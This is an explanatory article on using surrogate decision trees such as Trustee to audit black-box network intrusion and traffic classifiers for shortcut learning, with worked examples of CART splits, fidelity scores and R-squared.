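# Decision-Tree Surrogates for Checking Black-Box Security Classifiers: Fidelity, Complexity and the Trust Report

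## What a surrogate decision tree is and why security models are tested with one

A surrogate decision tree is a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions, trained to copy the outputs of a more complicated model so that people can read the copy instead. Researchers in network security use such trees to check whether a detector with excellent test scores has learned anything about the traffic it is supposed to judge. For example, one neural network scored at least 99.9% on every reported metric when separating VPN traffic (traffic inside an encrypted tunnel) from other traffic. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) fitted a tree to this network in *AI/ML for Network Security*, and three questions were enough to reproduce all of its test decisions. All three were about bytes whose meaning differed between the two classes only because the recordings had different layouts.

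That network is a black-box model, which means anyone can query it for outputs but can't directly read how it produces them. Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee to examine it. Trustee takes a trained model and a dataset and returns a surrogate tree, along with a trust report for an expert to inspect.

### What a detector takes in, and what its test score leaves open

A network intrusion detector analyzes packets, the small blocks of data that computers exchange. Many detectors group the packets of one conversation between two machines into a flow and describe it with numbers called features, such as how long it lasted, how many bytes went each way, and which port it used (a number that directs traffic to a particular service on a machine). CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of staged attacks, has 78 such features per flow, and a classifier trained on it labels each flow as benign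 or as one of 13 attacks. Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many small neural networks, outputs an anomaly score instead. It learns to reconstruct 115 running statistics about the packet stream during a period of normal traffic, and its reconstruction error is the score. Operators choose a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm.

Developers usually grade such models by splitting the dataset at random, training on one part and scoring the model on the rest. This measures how well the model does on more data from the same source, which *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls a low bar. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the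 top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

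Network data can have this weakness by accident. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained a detector on CTU-13, a collection of flow records from ordinary machines and from machines infected with real malware. The detector relied heavily on a flow's start time and on its source port, which operating systems assign more or less arbitrarily. When the researchers moved the start time of one benign flow back by four weeks, the model's rating changed from 65% likely to be malicious to 94% likely to be benign. Both features are good predictors within CTU-13, so using them improves a model's score on a held-out part of CTU-13.

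Careless splitting of the data makes the problem worse. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a paper on encrypted traffic, notes that splitting packets at random can put packets from the same flow in both the training and test sets, so the model is tested on data closely related to its training data. Keeping whole flows together prevents this, but header values peculiar to one host or recording session can still appear in both sets if flows from that host or session do.

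The make-up of a dataset can also reveal its labels. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) audited a benchmark of 3.6 million flows. Attacks made up 86% of the flows in its recordings of ARP spoofing, where an attacker impersonates another machine on the local network. They made up only 0.15% in its recordings of DNS beaconing, where infected machines contact the attacker through domain-name lookups. Any field that identifies the recording therefore helps a model predict the label. A model that never raised an alarm on the beaconing recordings would also be right about 99.85% of their flows.

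According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, most of the widely used intrusion-detection benchmarks have flaws that compromise evaluation, and these flaws are associated with poor performance in operation. The dataset behind the VPN classifier is still a popular benchmark, although *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that it contains flow identifiers that are specific to single applications and may encode the class. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the problem partly to a shortage of good public data. They say that privacy and commercial secrecy keep most real traffic from being released, and that the data that is public is often synthetic, recorded on a small testbed, or too heavily anonymised to be of much use.

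### How a decision tree works

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, each between one feature and one threshold. Take ten invented flows with two features, packets per second and mean packet size. Three are floods, fast and made of large packets. Two are slow scans with tiny packets. The other five are ordinary traffic, slow and with larger packets. This tree sorts them all correctly:

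```
packets per second > 100              -> attack  (3 flows)
packets per second <= 100
    mean packet size <= 60 bytes      -> attack  (2 flows)
    mean packet size > 60 bytes       -> benign  (5 flows)
```

The three end points are the leaves, and the path from the first comparison (the root) to a leaf is a branch. Each branch can be read as a rule. The middle branch is "if a flow has at most 100 packets per second and a mean packet size of at most 60 bytes, then it is an attack".

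Trustee finds its splits with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm from the 1980s. At each point in the tree, CART compares candidate splits, each made of a feature and a threshold, and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups purest. A common measure of impurity, which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used programming library, sets out, is the Gini index:

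Gini = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of class k in the group. A group with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. CART averages the scores of the two new groups, weighted by their size.

The ten flows, five attacks and five benign, start with a Gini index of 0.5. Splitting on packet rate gives a pure group of three and a mixed group of seven (two attacks, five benign) with an index of 0.41, for a weighted average of 0.29. Splitting on packet size first would give a pure group of two and a mixed group of eight (three attacks, five benign) with an index of 0.47, for a weighted average of 0.38. CART puts packet rate at the root because its average is lower. It then repeats the search on the mixed group of seven, where splitting on packet size separates the two attacks from the five benign flows. When the target is a number, such as Kitsune's anomaly score, each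 leaf holds the average of its samples, and CART typically chooses the splits that most reduce the squared distance from those averages.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete. Unless constrained, CART also tends to grow large trees that overfit their data, and a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. These problems are more serious when the tree is used to explain another model than when it is used only for prediction, and much of Trustee is designed to address them.

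### Copying the model instead of the truth

A surrogate decision tree is trained on the same inputs as an ordinary decision tree, but its targets are the black box's outputs instead of the true labels.

Suppose a black box flags the three floods in the example but misses both slow scans. CART, trained on those outputs, produces a tree with a single split that labels flows above 100 packets per second as attacks and all others as benign. This tree is a worse detector than the one with three leaves, but it matches the black box on all ten flows, so an expert who knows about slow scans can quickly see that the black box misses them. Fitting the tree only requires querying the model, so the method works equally well for a neural network, a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) or any other model that returns predictions.

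Surrogates therefore need their own score, called fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true labels. The table shows four flows whose true label is attack.

| Black box's output | Surrogate's output | Match for fidelity? | Surrogate accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | attack | yes | yes |
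| benign | benign | yes | no |
| benign | attack | no | yes |
| attack | benign | no | no |

The surrogate's fidelity and accuracy are both 50% here, but on different flows. A surrogate is useful in cases like the second row, where it has copied a mistake that somebody may want to know about. In the third row, the surrogate gives the right answer, which lowers its fidelity because the black box was wrong. Trustee therefore picks among its candidate trees by fidelity. In the cases that Jacobs and colleagues compared, picking by accuracy made no significant difference, but those black boxes were almost always right on their datasets, so the two scores could not differ much.

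A surrogate tree is a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset. A local explanation covers one decision or a small region around it. The best-known local tools, LIME and SHAP, attribute a single prediction to the features that pushed it one way or the other. This suits an analyst who wants to know why a particular alarm went off. It suits a general audit less well, because somebody has to choose which decisions to examine, and Jacobs and colleagues object that this choice can make the resulting picture misleading. A tree can also explain a single decision, since a reader can follow one flow down its branch, but a surrogate's branch can account for the black box's decision only if the two models agree on that flow.

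Surrogates are also post-hoc, meaning that they are built after the black box is trained and do not change it. The alternative is to use a readable model, such as a linear regression or a short decision tree, as the detector itself. Some researchers think high-stakes work should use only such models. Jacobs and colleagues reply that network data is too rich in meaning for this to be practical in general. Even among readable models, Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* would apply the phrase "entirely interpretable" only to the simplest, such as very short trees, "if at all".

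### Underspecification and the three faults

Trustee is meant to expose a defect called underspecification. The term comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. To detect this, they retrained models while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes a model's starting point. The retrained models scored about the same on held-out data, but their results varied on purpose-built stress tests.

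D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where a model scores better on the training data by using the wrong feature. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The best-scoring model on such pictures has to use the ink, so one would expect every retrained copy to share the defect.

Jacobs and colleagues use the word more loosely, to ask whether a model succeeds because it captured some essential structure of the problem or because of regularities it happened to pick up. The ink marks count in this sense too. The looser sense suits a surrogate tree better, because a tree fitted to one trained model describes that model and can't by itself show whether a copy trained with another seed would have behaved differently.

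They call the unwanted regularities "inductive biases", but in machine learning the term usually means any assumption that guides what a model learns, including the choice of architecture. No model can learn without some assumptions of this kind, and D'Amour and colleagues describe "credible inductive biases" as a goal.

Trustee's users look for three kinds of fault. A shortcut is an easy feature that separates the classes in the dataset but has little to do with the task. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of TCP timestamps, an optional header field. In some datasets they can uniquely identify a mobile app, but this shortcut fails once devices randomise the timestamps or switch them off. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not outside it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues,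 2020) describes an intrusion dataset in which a large share of the attacks comes from one network region, so a model may learn a range of IP addresses instead of anything about attacks. An out-of-distribution failure occurs when a model fails on inputs from a different distribution than its training data, such as the same attack with different timing. Willinger and colleagues compare shortcuts to cheating, spurious correlations to lucky guesses and out-of-distribution failure to rote learning.

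Spurious correlations, shortcuts and out-of-distribution failures overlap. Arp and colleagues define spurious correlations as artefacts that create "shortcut patterns". Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that pass standard tests and fail under harder conditions, so their definition includes out-of-distribution failure. The detector that learned an IP range fits all three descriptions because the dataset contains the correlation, the model uses it as a shortcut, and the detector fails when an attack comes from another address. Out-of-distribution failure is broader than the other two, since a detector can rely on a real trait of an attack and still miss a variant that lacks it.

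Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on what the system is for. Arp and colleagues note that an artefact for one system may be a valid signal for another. For example, an address range is a poor definition of an attack but is useful for blocking a network that is currently hostile. Arp and colleagues advise developers to state the objective in advance and check what the model learned against it. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 papers they surveyed from leading security conferences.

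### What a finding proves

Jacobs and colleagues treat any one of these faults as proof that the model is underspecified and cannot be trusted, where trusting a model means being comfortable with handing control to it. Finding no fault does not show that the model can be trusted, because the search may have missed one. Proving that an arbitrary black box is free of underspecification remains, in their words, "an unsolved problem".

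A suspicious-looking tree can have an innocent explanation, so the fault has to be confirmed. If a handful of features is enough to classify nearly everything, the model may have found a shortcut, or the problem may be easy and need no machine learning. Jacobs and colleagues accept that the trust report is generally insufficient for a diagnosis. Someone who knows the traffic has to work out what the features mean and then test the black box itself, for instance by altering the suspect bytes and seeing whether its outputs change.

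A judgment that a model "cannot be trusted" is also limited to the data the model was trained on and the task it was trained for. Jacobs and colleagues showed that Kitsune's success against one simulated botnet attack depended mainly on traffic volume, but they added that this did not make it unfit to detect other attacks, given representative training data.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from network traffic. Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models, including classifiers that identify devices and operating systems from their traffic and a video-streaming system unrelated to security. They could use only models with public code and data, and they say that such a small set is in no way representative of the field. Detectors of malware or vulnerable code can have the same faults; Arp and colleagues found notable spurious correlations in the data behind a vulnerability-discovery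 system. However, trees for traffic models are relatively easy to interpret because public standards document what each header field means. An expert who finds a particular byte at the root can look up what it should contain.

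## Preparing the model and data, and fitting the tree

A surrogate tree can only reflect what the black box returns for the inputs it receives, so several choices made before the algorithm starts strongly affect the result.

### Getting the model to answer queries

Trustee needs only a model with a predict function that takes a table (one row per flow or packet, one column per feature) and returns one output per row. Models built with common libraries such as scikit-learn already have this function, but research detectors often don't. In *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee to four neural-network detectors. Only Kitsune's code supplied a model and data that Trustee could use directly. HorusEye's code was a command-line script with no predict function. HELAD also lacked one, and its method of calculating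 anomaly scores didn't fit Trustee's interface. ENIDrift had a predict function, but it couldn't read a table. Kumar and Thing modified the code of these three to work with Trustee. They left out a fifth detector, Deep ResNIDS, because its code for turning packets into features isn't public.

Trustee still needs less from a model than some other tools do. LIME requires a function that returns class probabilities, and none of the four detectors had one, so Kumar and Thing had to drop LIME from their comparison.

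A predict function of this kind handles each row separately, so it is less suited to detectors whose output depends on earlier rows. HELAD, for example, passes its results through an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier inputs. Trustee samples rows at random, which breaks up their order. The tree therefore has no access to the information such a model retains, unless the features summarise the recent past, as Kitsune's running statistics do.

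### Choosing the outputs, the data and the features

Trustee can fit a classification tree to labels or a regression tree to scores. Jacobs and colleagues fitted a regression tree to Kitsune's scores. In their run, benign traffic scored no higher than about 6.9, while anomalous traffic reached 14. They could instead have set a threshold at 7 and fitted a classification tree to the resulting alarms. That tree would describe what pushes traffic over the threshold, which is what an operator acts on, but it would not distinguish a score of 7.1 from one of 14. It would also need refitting if the threshold changed.

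A regression tree preserves the differences between scores, even those that don't matter. CART can keep splitting a group as long as its scores differ, and two harmless packets usually have different scores. The unpruned regression tree that Kumar and Thing extracted from Kitsune had 133,377 nodes.

For a basic analysis, Jacobs and colleagues recommend querying the model on its training data, although Trustee accepts other datasets. The model learned its regularities from this data, so a shortcut it learned should be visible there. However, a model such as a random forest usually classifies nearly all of its training data correctly. A tree fitted to its predictions on that data will therefore look much like a tree fitted to the true labels, and will show few of the model's mistakes. Seeing those mistakes requires traffic that the model was not trained on.

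For an anomaly detector such as Kitsune, the training data may be unusable for fitting the tree, because it is all normal traffic and would give the tree no examples with high scores. Jacobs and colleagues used 300,000 packets from both the benign and the attack traffic in a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices.

The tree's rules are written in terms of the table's columns, so the choice of columns affects how easy the rules are to read. Any network engineer can understand a rule about mean packet size. nPrintML, an intrusion detector that Jacobs and colleagues examined, works from individual bits. It describes each of the first five packets of a flow with 896 features, for 4,480 in total. Each feature is one bit of a packet header and has the value 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet has no such bit. A typical rule in its surrogate tree tests whether `pkt_0_ipv4_ttl_2` is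 at most 0.5. This feature is one bit of the time-to-live field (a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through) in the first packet's IPv4 header. A threshold of 0.5 separates packets where the bit is 1 from all others, and a threshold of −0.5 separates packets that lack the bit from those that have it. These rules are tedious to read, but an expert can decode them because a public standard defines the position of every bit.

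ENIDrift's inputs can't be decoded in this way. It uses a technique from language processing to turn each packet into a vector of 200 numbers, and no single number has an agreed meaning. Kumar and Thing's unpruned tree for ENIDrift on the Mirai recording had only five nodes, but it split on components of that vector, so an analyst can't check its rules against anything known about networks.

### Rare attacks

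Security datasets are usually imbalanced, and CIC-IDS-2017 is an extreme case. Jacobs and colleagues held out a quarter of it for testing and reported 3 samples of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory, and 680,000 samples of DDoS, in which many machines flood one target. The DDoS figure looks too high, although Heartbleed is very rare next to the common classes whatever the exact count. They give 593,123 samples as 30% of the data they used for the tree, which implies a training set of about 1.98 million flows and a test split of about 659,000 across all classes.

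Fitting a tree to such data gives little weight to the rare class. A group of 680,000 DDoS flows and 3 Heartbleed flows has a Gini index below 0.00001, so isolating the three barely improves purity, and CART will choose almost any other split instead. If the training data held nine Heartbleed flows, three times as many as the test split, a random 30% sample would contain about three. A tree that mislabelled all three would still match the black box on more than 99.99% of the sample. Even if the tree had grown a Heartbleed branch, Trustee's pruning would probably discard it, because it keeps the branches that classify the most samples.

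Jacobs and colleagues dealt with this by random oversampling, which copies samples of the rare classes until every class is the same size. The dataset has 14 classes, so each should make up about 7% of it after balancing. In the tree they published, the Heartbleed leaf and the leaves for two password-guessing attacks each hold 7% of the samples. The pruned tree had only three main branches, and one of them was for Heartbleed.

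Oversampling changes the percentages printed on the tree's branches, so they no longer match the proportions in the original traffic. The copies add no variety, so if the original Heartbleed flows all came from one session with one tool, the balanced dataset repeats that session thousands of times. Jacobs and colleagues also retrained the random forest on the balanced data before extracting the tree, so their tree describes the retrained forest. To examine a detector already in use, one would have to leave the model unchanged and balance only the data given to Trustee.

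### Where the tree's training points come from

After preparing the model and data, we choose which inputs the black box will label. We can use the given dataset and also generate new inputs, since the black box can label any input. CART has a known weakness in that each split divides the data, so splits near the bottom of the tree rest on very few samples. Generating more inputs helps with this.

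*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents Trepan, a method for explaining neural networks. Trepan generates as many inputs as it needs at every node. For example, if a node holds only flows with more than 100 packets per second, Trepan generates more inputs that meet this condition. It chooses a random value for each feature, according to how often such values occur in the training data, and uses the network to label the inputs. In the paper's experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split.

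Trepan also decides where to grow the tree next by looking for the place where fidelity has most to gain. It scores each node n as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is how often the tree matches the network on those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first. Its splits can combine conditions, for example "at least two of these three are true", which makes for fewer nodes but harder ones to read. A node stops growing once Trepan is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class, and the whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set to 15 internal nodes. On four datasets, none of them about networks, the trees matched their neural networks on 86% to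 96% of test examples.

Trepan draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a two-packet flow that carries a gigabyte. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) introduces dtextract, which reduces this problem by first fitting a mixture of bell curves to the data. Each curve covers a cluster of similar inputs, so a generated input tends to resemble some cluster. To split a leaf, dtextract draws new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, labels them with the black box and picks the split that most reduces Gini impurity. It stops at a set number of nodes, or earlier if no split helps. Its trees had higher fidelity than plain CART trees on all 12 of the further benchmark tasks in the paper. For a random forest that classified breast tumours, for example, the dtextract tree had an F1-score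 of 0.957 against the forest's outputs, compared with 0.945 for CART.

Network data would be a harder test for this kind of sampling. Bell curves describe port numbers and header bits poorly, and many combinations of header fields break a protocol's rules. A black box will still label these impossible packets, and the tree will then use splits to fit those labels.

Two other methods, VIPER and Metis, get new inputs by running a system. They are for reinforcement-learning policies, models that choose a series of actions to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is hard to copy because its actions affect its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how a learner that copies an expert driver from recordings will at some point drift towards the edge of the road. The expert never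 went there, so the learner has no example to follow and makes further errors. If the learner errs on a share ε of the expert's situations, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the learner's own policy to visit new states. The expert labels each state with the action it would have taken, and these examples join all the earlier ones for the next round of training. After several rounds, DAgger returns the policy that did best in validation. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

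VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, applies DAgger to decision trees and adds weights for how much each decision matters. Its weight for a state s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected total reward from s if the expert policy chooses every action, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the first action is a and the expert chooses the rest. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the reward lost by taking the worst action. If V is 10 and the worst action leads to a total of 2, the weight is 8. If the worst action leads to 9.5, the weight is 0.5, and VIPER draws that state one-sixteenth as often when it builds CART's training set. The resulting trees were about ten times smaller than DAgger's because they don't use nodes for decisions that make no difference. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies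 for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to networking in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, using a tool called Metis. One of the systems they explained was Pensieve, which chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video. Requesting a huge piece when the buffer is almost empty freezes the video, whereas requesting a slightly oversized one when conditions are stable does little harm, so the weights suit the problem well. When the tree deviates from the path the neural network would have taken, Metis returns control to the network and records the network's actions from that point. Pensieve's tree could reach 1,000 leaves, and pruning it to 200 reduced performance by less than 0.6%.

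| Method | Models it explains | Source of training points | Objective | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan | any classifier | the dataset plus inputs invented feature by feature | fidelity | leaves nearly pure, or a limit on nodes |
| dtextract | any model | inputs drawn from a fitted mixture of bell curves | fidelity | a set number of nodes, or no split helps |
| VIPER | reinforcement-learning policies | states the tree reaches when it is in control | reward | a set number of rounds |
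| Metis | networking policies | the network's own paths, and its corrections when the tree strays | reward | the tree follows the network closely |
| Trustee | any model | random samples of the given dataset | fidelity | a set number of rounds |

The table differs in two places from one that Jacobs and colleagues published. Jacobs and colleagues list dtextract's objective as accuracy, but its inventors measured accuracy against the black box's outputs, which is fidelity. They also give Metis a maximum number of iterations, while Meng and colleagues describe repeating the process until the tree's deviation from the network is "confined".

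Jacobs and colleagues object to fixing a tree's size in advance, as Trepan and dtextract do, because a small limit can exclude important rules. VIPER and Metis don't transfer to an intrusion classifier because it has no rewards to weight samples by, and its label for one flow normally doesn't affect which flow arrives next.

### Trustee's algorithm

Trustee keeps the repeated rounds of VIPER and Metis but works from a fixed dataset. It has four settings: the sample size (M), the number of inner rounds (N), the number of outer rounds (S) and the number of branches to keep (k). The steps below summarize the published pseudocode.

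1. Query the black box on every input in the dataset, and store each input with the black box's output. This labelled set is called D.
2. Draw M samples from D at random, each sample being equally likely.
3. Split them into a training part and a test part.
4. Fit a tree to the training part with CART.
5. Run the tree on the test part, and collect the samples where its output differs from the black box's.
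6. Query the black box on those samples, and add them with its outputs to D.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are N trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
8. Prune that tree to its k largest branches.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 until there are S pruned trees.
10. Return the pruned tree that agrees most, on average, with the others.

A single CART tree, grown without limits on all the data, can match the black box perfectly by memorising its outputs. The inner loop (steps 2 to 6) therefore gives each tree a different partial view of the data to test which features and thresholds are repeatedly useful. The outer loop guards against an unlucky draw that produces a faithful but unusual tree.

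Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with S = 10, N = 50, M = 30% of the dataset and k = 10, which means fitting 500 trees to return one. They advise adjusting M, N and S by comparing the tree's fidelity on training and test data. A large M can cause overfitting, while a small M can make the trees too crude and will probably require more outer rounds. The right k depends mostly on how many rules an expert is willing to read.

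By default, the Trustee software package runs a much lighter procedure than the published one. It keeps N = 50 and k = 10 but sets S to 5, for 250 trees in all. It sets M to 2,000 samples, whatever the size of the dataset, and uses 70% of them for training. On a dataset of 2 million flows, each tree would learn from 1,400 flows, compared with 420,000 under the published suggestion. A sample that small could easily contain no examples of a rare attack. Setting the `samples_size` argument to 0.3 restores the published fraction.

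### Two inner rounds on ten flows

The following ten invented flows illustrate the inner loop. The black box flags fast floods (flows 1 to 3) and slow scans with tiny packets (flows 4 and 5).

| Flow | Packets per second | Mean packet size (bytes) | Black box's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 500 | attack |
| 2 | 700 | 450 | attack |
| 3 | 400 | 520 | attack |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | attack |
| 5 | 8 | 50 | attack |
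| 6 | 20 | 600 | benign |
| 7 | 35 | 700 | benign |
| 8 | 3 | 400 | benign |
| 9 | 60 | 900 | benign |
| 10 | 45 | 250 | benign |

Three samples would be too few to fit anything, so M is 7 here, with five flows for training and two for testing. Say the first draw puts flows 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9 in the training part and flows 4 and 10 in the test part. CART finds that packet rate separates the five training flows perfectly. It places the threshold halfway between 60 and 400, so the tree has one question:

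```
packets per second > 230    -> attack
packets per second <= 230   -> benign
```

The tree labels both test flows, 4 and 10, benign. The black box also labels flow 10 benign, but it labels flow 4 an attack, so the tree's fidelity on the test part is one out of two. Trustee queries the black box about flow 4 again, gets the same label, and adds the flow to D. Two of D's 11 entries are now flow 4, so the chance of picking it on any single draw has risen from 10% to 18%.

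In the second round, suppose the training part consists of flows 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the test part of flow 10 and the second copy of flow 4. Packet rate is still the best first split, now at 360, halfway between 20 and 700. This leaves flow 4 in a group with two benign flows. One of them is slower than flow 4 and the other is faster, so packet rate can't isolate it with one more question, but packet size can:

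```
packets per second > 360             -> attack
packets per second <= 360
    mean packet size <= 220 bytes    -> attack
    mean packet size > 220 bytes     -> benign
```

This tree matches the black box on both test flows, so it scores higher than the first tree, and Trustee would keep it if the loop ended here. That would be the right choice, because this tree matches the black box on all ten flows and the first tree matched on only eight. But the perfect test score is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the two test flows was also in the tree's training data.

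### What the feedback step does

Jacobs and colleagues trace the feedback step (steps 5 and 6) to imitation learning. As in DAgger, the student makes mistakes, the expert corrects them, and the corrections join the dataset. In DAgger, the student's mistakes lead it into states that no earlier example covered, so the expert's labels for those states are new information. In Trustee's pseudocode, however, every corrected sample is drawn from D, which starts as the given dataset and only ever receives copies of its own members. If the black box always gives the same output for the same input, querying it again for these samples is redundant. The step therefore changes how much weight each sample has but explores no new inputs, although Jacobs and colleagues don't describe it in these terms.

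In this respect the step is closer to boosting, which fits a series of models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Unlike boosting, which combines all of its models, Trustee keeps only one. DAgger is also less useful for a classifier, because a surrogate tree's errors don't change the next flow.

The paper is inconsistent about where the corrections are added. The pseudocode and one passage of the text add them to D, the full labelled dataset, but another passage adds them to D′, the sample drawn for the current round. Only adding them to D can work, because Trustee draws a new D′ at the start of every round and any corrections added to the previous one would be lost.

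The pseudocode also never resets D between outer rounds, so corrections accumulate over the whole run. Suppose M is 593,123, as in one of the Heartbleed experiments, 30% of each sample goes to testing, and each tree disagrees with the black box on 1% of its test part. Each inner round then adds about 1,800 copies to D, and 500 rounds add about 890,000, which would make D 45% larger than at the start. Later outer rounds would start with a dataset that earlier rounds had changed, so the S trees that Trustee compares at the end are not fully independent.

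The pseudocode counts a sample as an error whenever the tree's output differs from the black box's, which works for labels but not for regression. A leaf's average will almost never exactly equal a score such as Kitsune's, so a literal implementation would copy nearly every test sample instead of only those the tree predicts poorly. A workable version needs some tolerance, which the pseudocode doesn't specify.

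The copies also weaken the test in step 5, as the example showed with flow 4. If one copy of a flow falls in the training part and another in the test part, the tree can score well on an input it has memorised. This, too, is an inference from the pseudocode. Duplicates may be present from the first round, because the pseudocode specifies independent uniform draws, which strictly means that the same flow can be drawn twice. With M at 30% of the data and a 70/30 split, about 19% of the test samples would then have a duplicate in the training part before any feedback. Oversampling makes this worse for the rare classes it is supposed to help. If D holds thousands of copies of nine Heartbleed flows, every test part will contain flows that are also in the training part.

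Jacobs and colleagues tested the value of the feedback by running Trustee with and without it on three of their models. It made no useful difference for the VPN classifier, whose tree had at most 7 nodes, or for nPrintML, whose tree had at most 47. For the random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, where trees grew to as many as 1,491 nodes, feedback made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. It is plausible that feedback helps with large trees on unbalanced data, where CART has too few examples of some decisions, but the evidence comes from a single model. Feedback also does far less than pruning to make the tree usable, since a tree with 1,200 nodes is no more readable than one with 1,500.

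An easy way to get a cleaner fidelity score than the one the inner loop produces is to set some data aside before oversampling and fitting, keep it from Trustee, and compare the outputs of the final tree and the black box on it. The worked example in the Trustee documentation follows this pattern. It trains a random forest on 70% of a small dataset of flower measurements, gives Trustee only that 70%, and scores both the full and pruned trees against the forest's predictions for the remaining 30%.

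## Measuring fidelity with R-squared and related scores

A fidelity score compares the black box's outputs with the surrogate tree's outputs for the same inputs. Trustee uses R-squared when the outputs are numbers, such as Kitsune's anomaly scores, and the F1-score when they are classes, such as "benign" and "DDoS". Jacobs and colleagues list a fidelity of 0.99 for six of their seven models and 1.00 for the seventh. These figures mix the two scores, and an R-squared of 0.99 doesn't mean the same as an F1-score of 0.99.

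### The R-squared formula

Call the black box's output for input i bᵢ, the tree's output tᵢ, and the average of the black box's outputs b̄. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(bᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

The top sum is the tree's squared error, and the bottom sum is the squared error of predicting b̄ for every input. A score of 1 means that the tree matches every output, and 0 means that it does only as well as the constant prediction. A negative score means that it does worse, and there is no lower limit. At −1, for example, the tree's squared error is twice that of the constant prediction.

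The formula uses the black box's outputs as the reference, so the true labels don't appear in it. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the same formula to score local surrogates, but calculates it on invented variations of a single data point, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on recorded traffic.

Scikit-learn's *r2_score* takes the reference values first and the predictions second, and swapping them generally changes the result. Trustee's regression example, which copies a neural network trained on diabetes data, uses this function to measure both accuracy and fidelity. It compares the network's and the tree's predictions with the true values to measure each model's accuracy, and uses the network's predictions as the reference to measure the tree's fidelity. A user who passes the wrong column gets a plausible number and no error message.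 According to Trustee's reference pages, the trust report assumes a classifier unless the user sets `is_classify` to False, so anyone who analyses an anomaly score has to change that setting.

### What a high R-squared can hide

Suppose a detector gives flows scores of 0, 2, 10 and 14, each equally often. A tree with a single split separates the two low scores from the two high ones, predicting 1 for the low group and 12 for the high group. Its squared error is 1 on every flow in the low group and 4 on every flow in the high group, for an average of 2.5. The detector's scores average 6.5, and their average squared distance from 6.5 is 32.75. R-squared is therefore 1 − 2.5/32.75, or 0.92.

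Yet this tree does not explain why one flow scores 10 and another 14, and its R-squared on either half alone is 0. This matters if the operator's alarm threshold falls within the range of scores in one half. With a threshold of 11, the detector raises an alarm for the quarter of flows that score 14. The tree predicts 12 for the whole high half, so it would raise an alarm for half of all flows, and the detector would not raise half of those alarms.

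R-squared is easier to interpret when converted to an error. The tree's typical error (its root mean squared error) is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the black box's outputs. An R-squared of 0.99 means a typical error of a tenth of a standard deviation, 0.94 means about a quarter, and 0.72 means more than half. In the example, an R-squared of 0.92 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 14.

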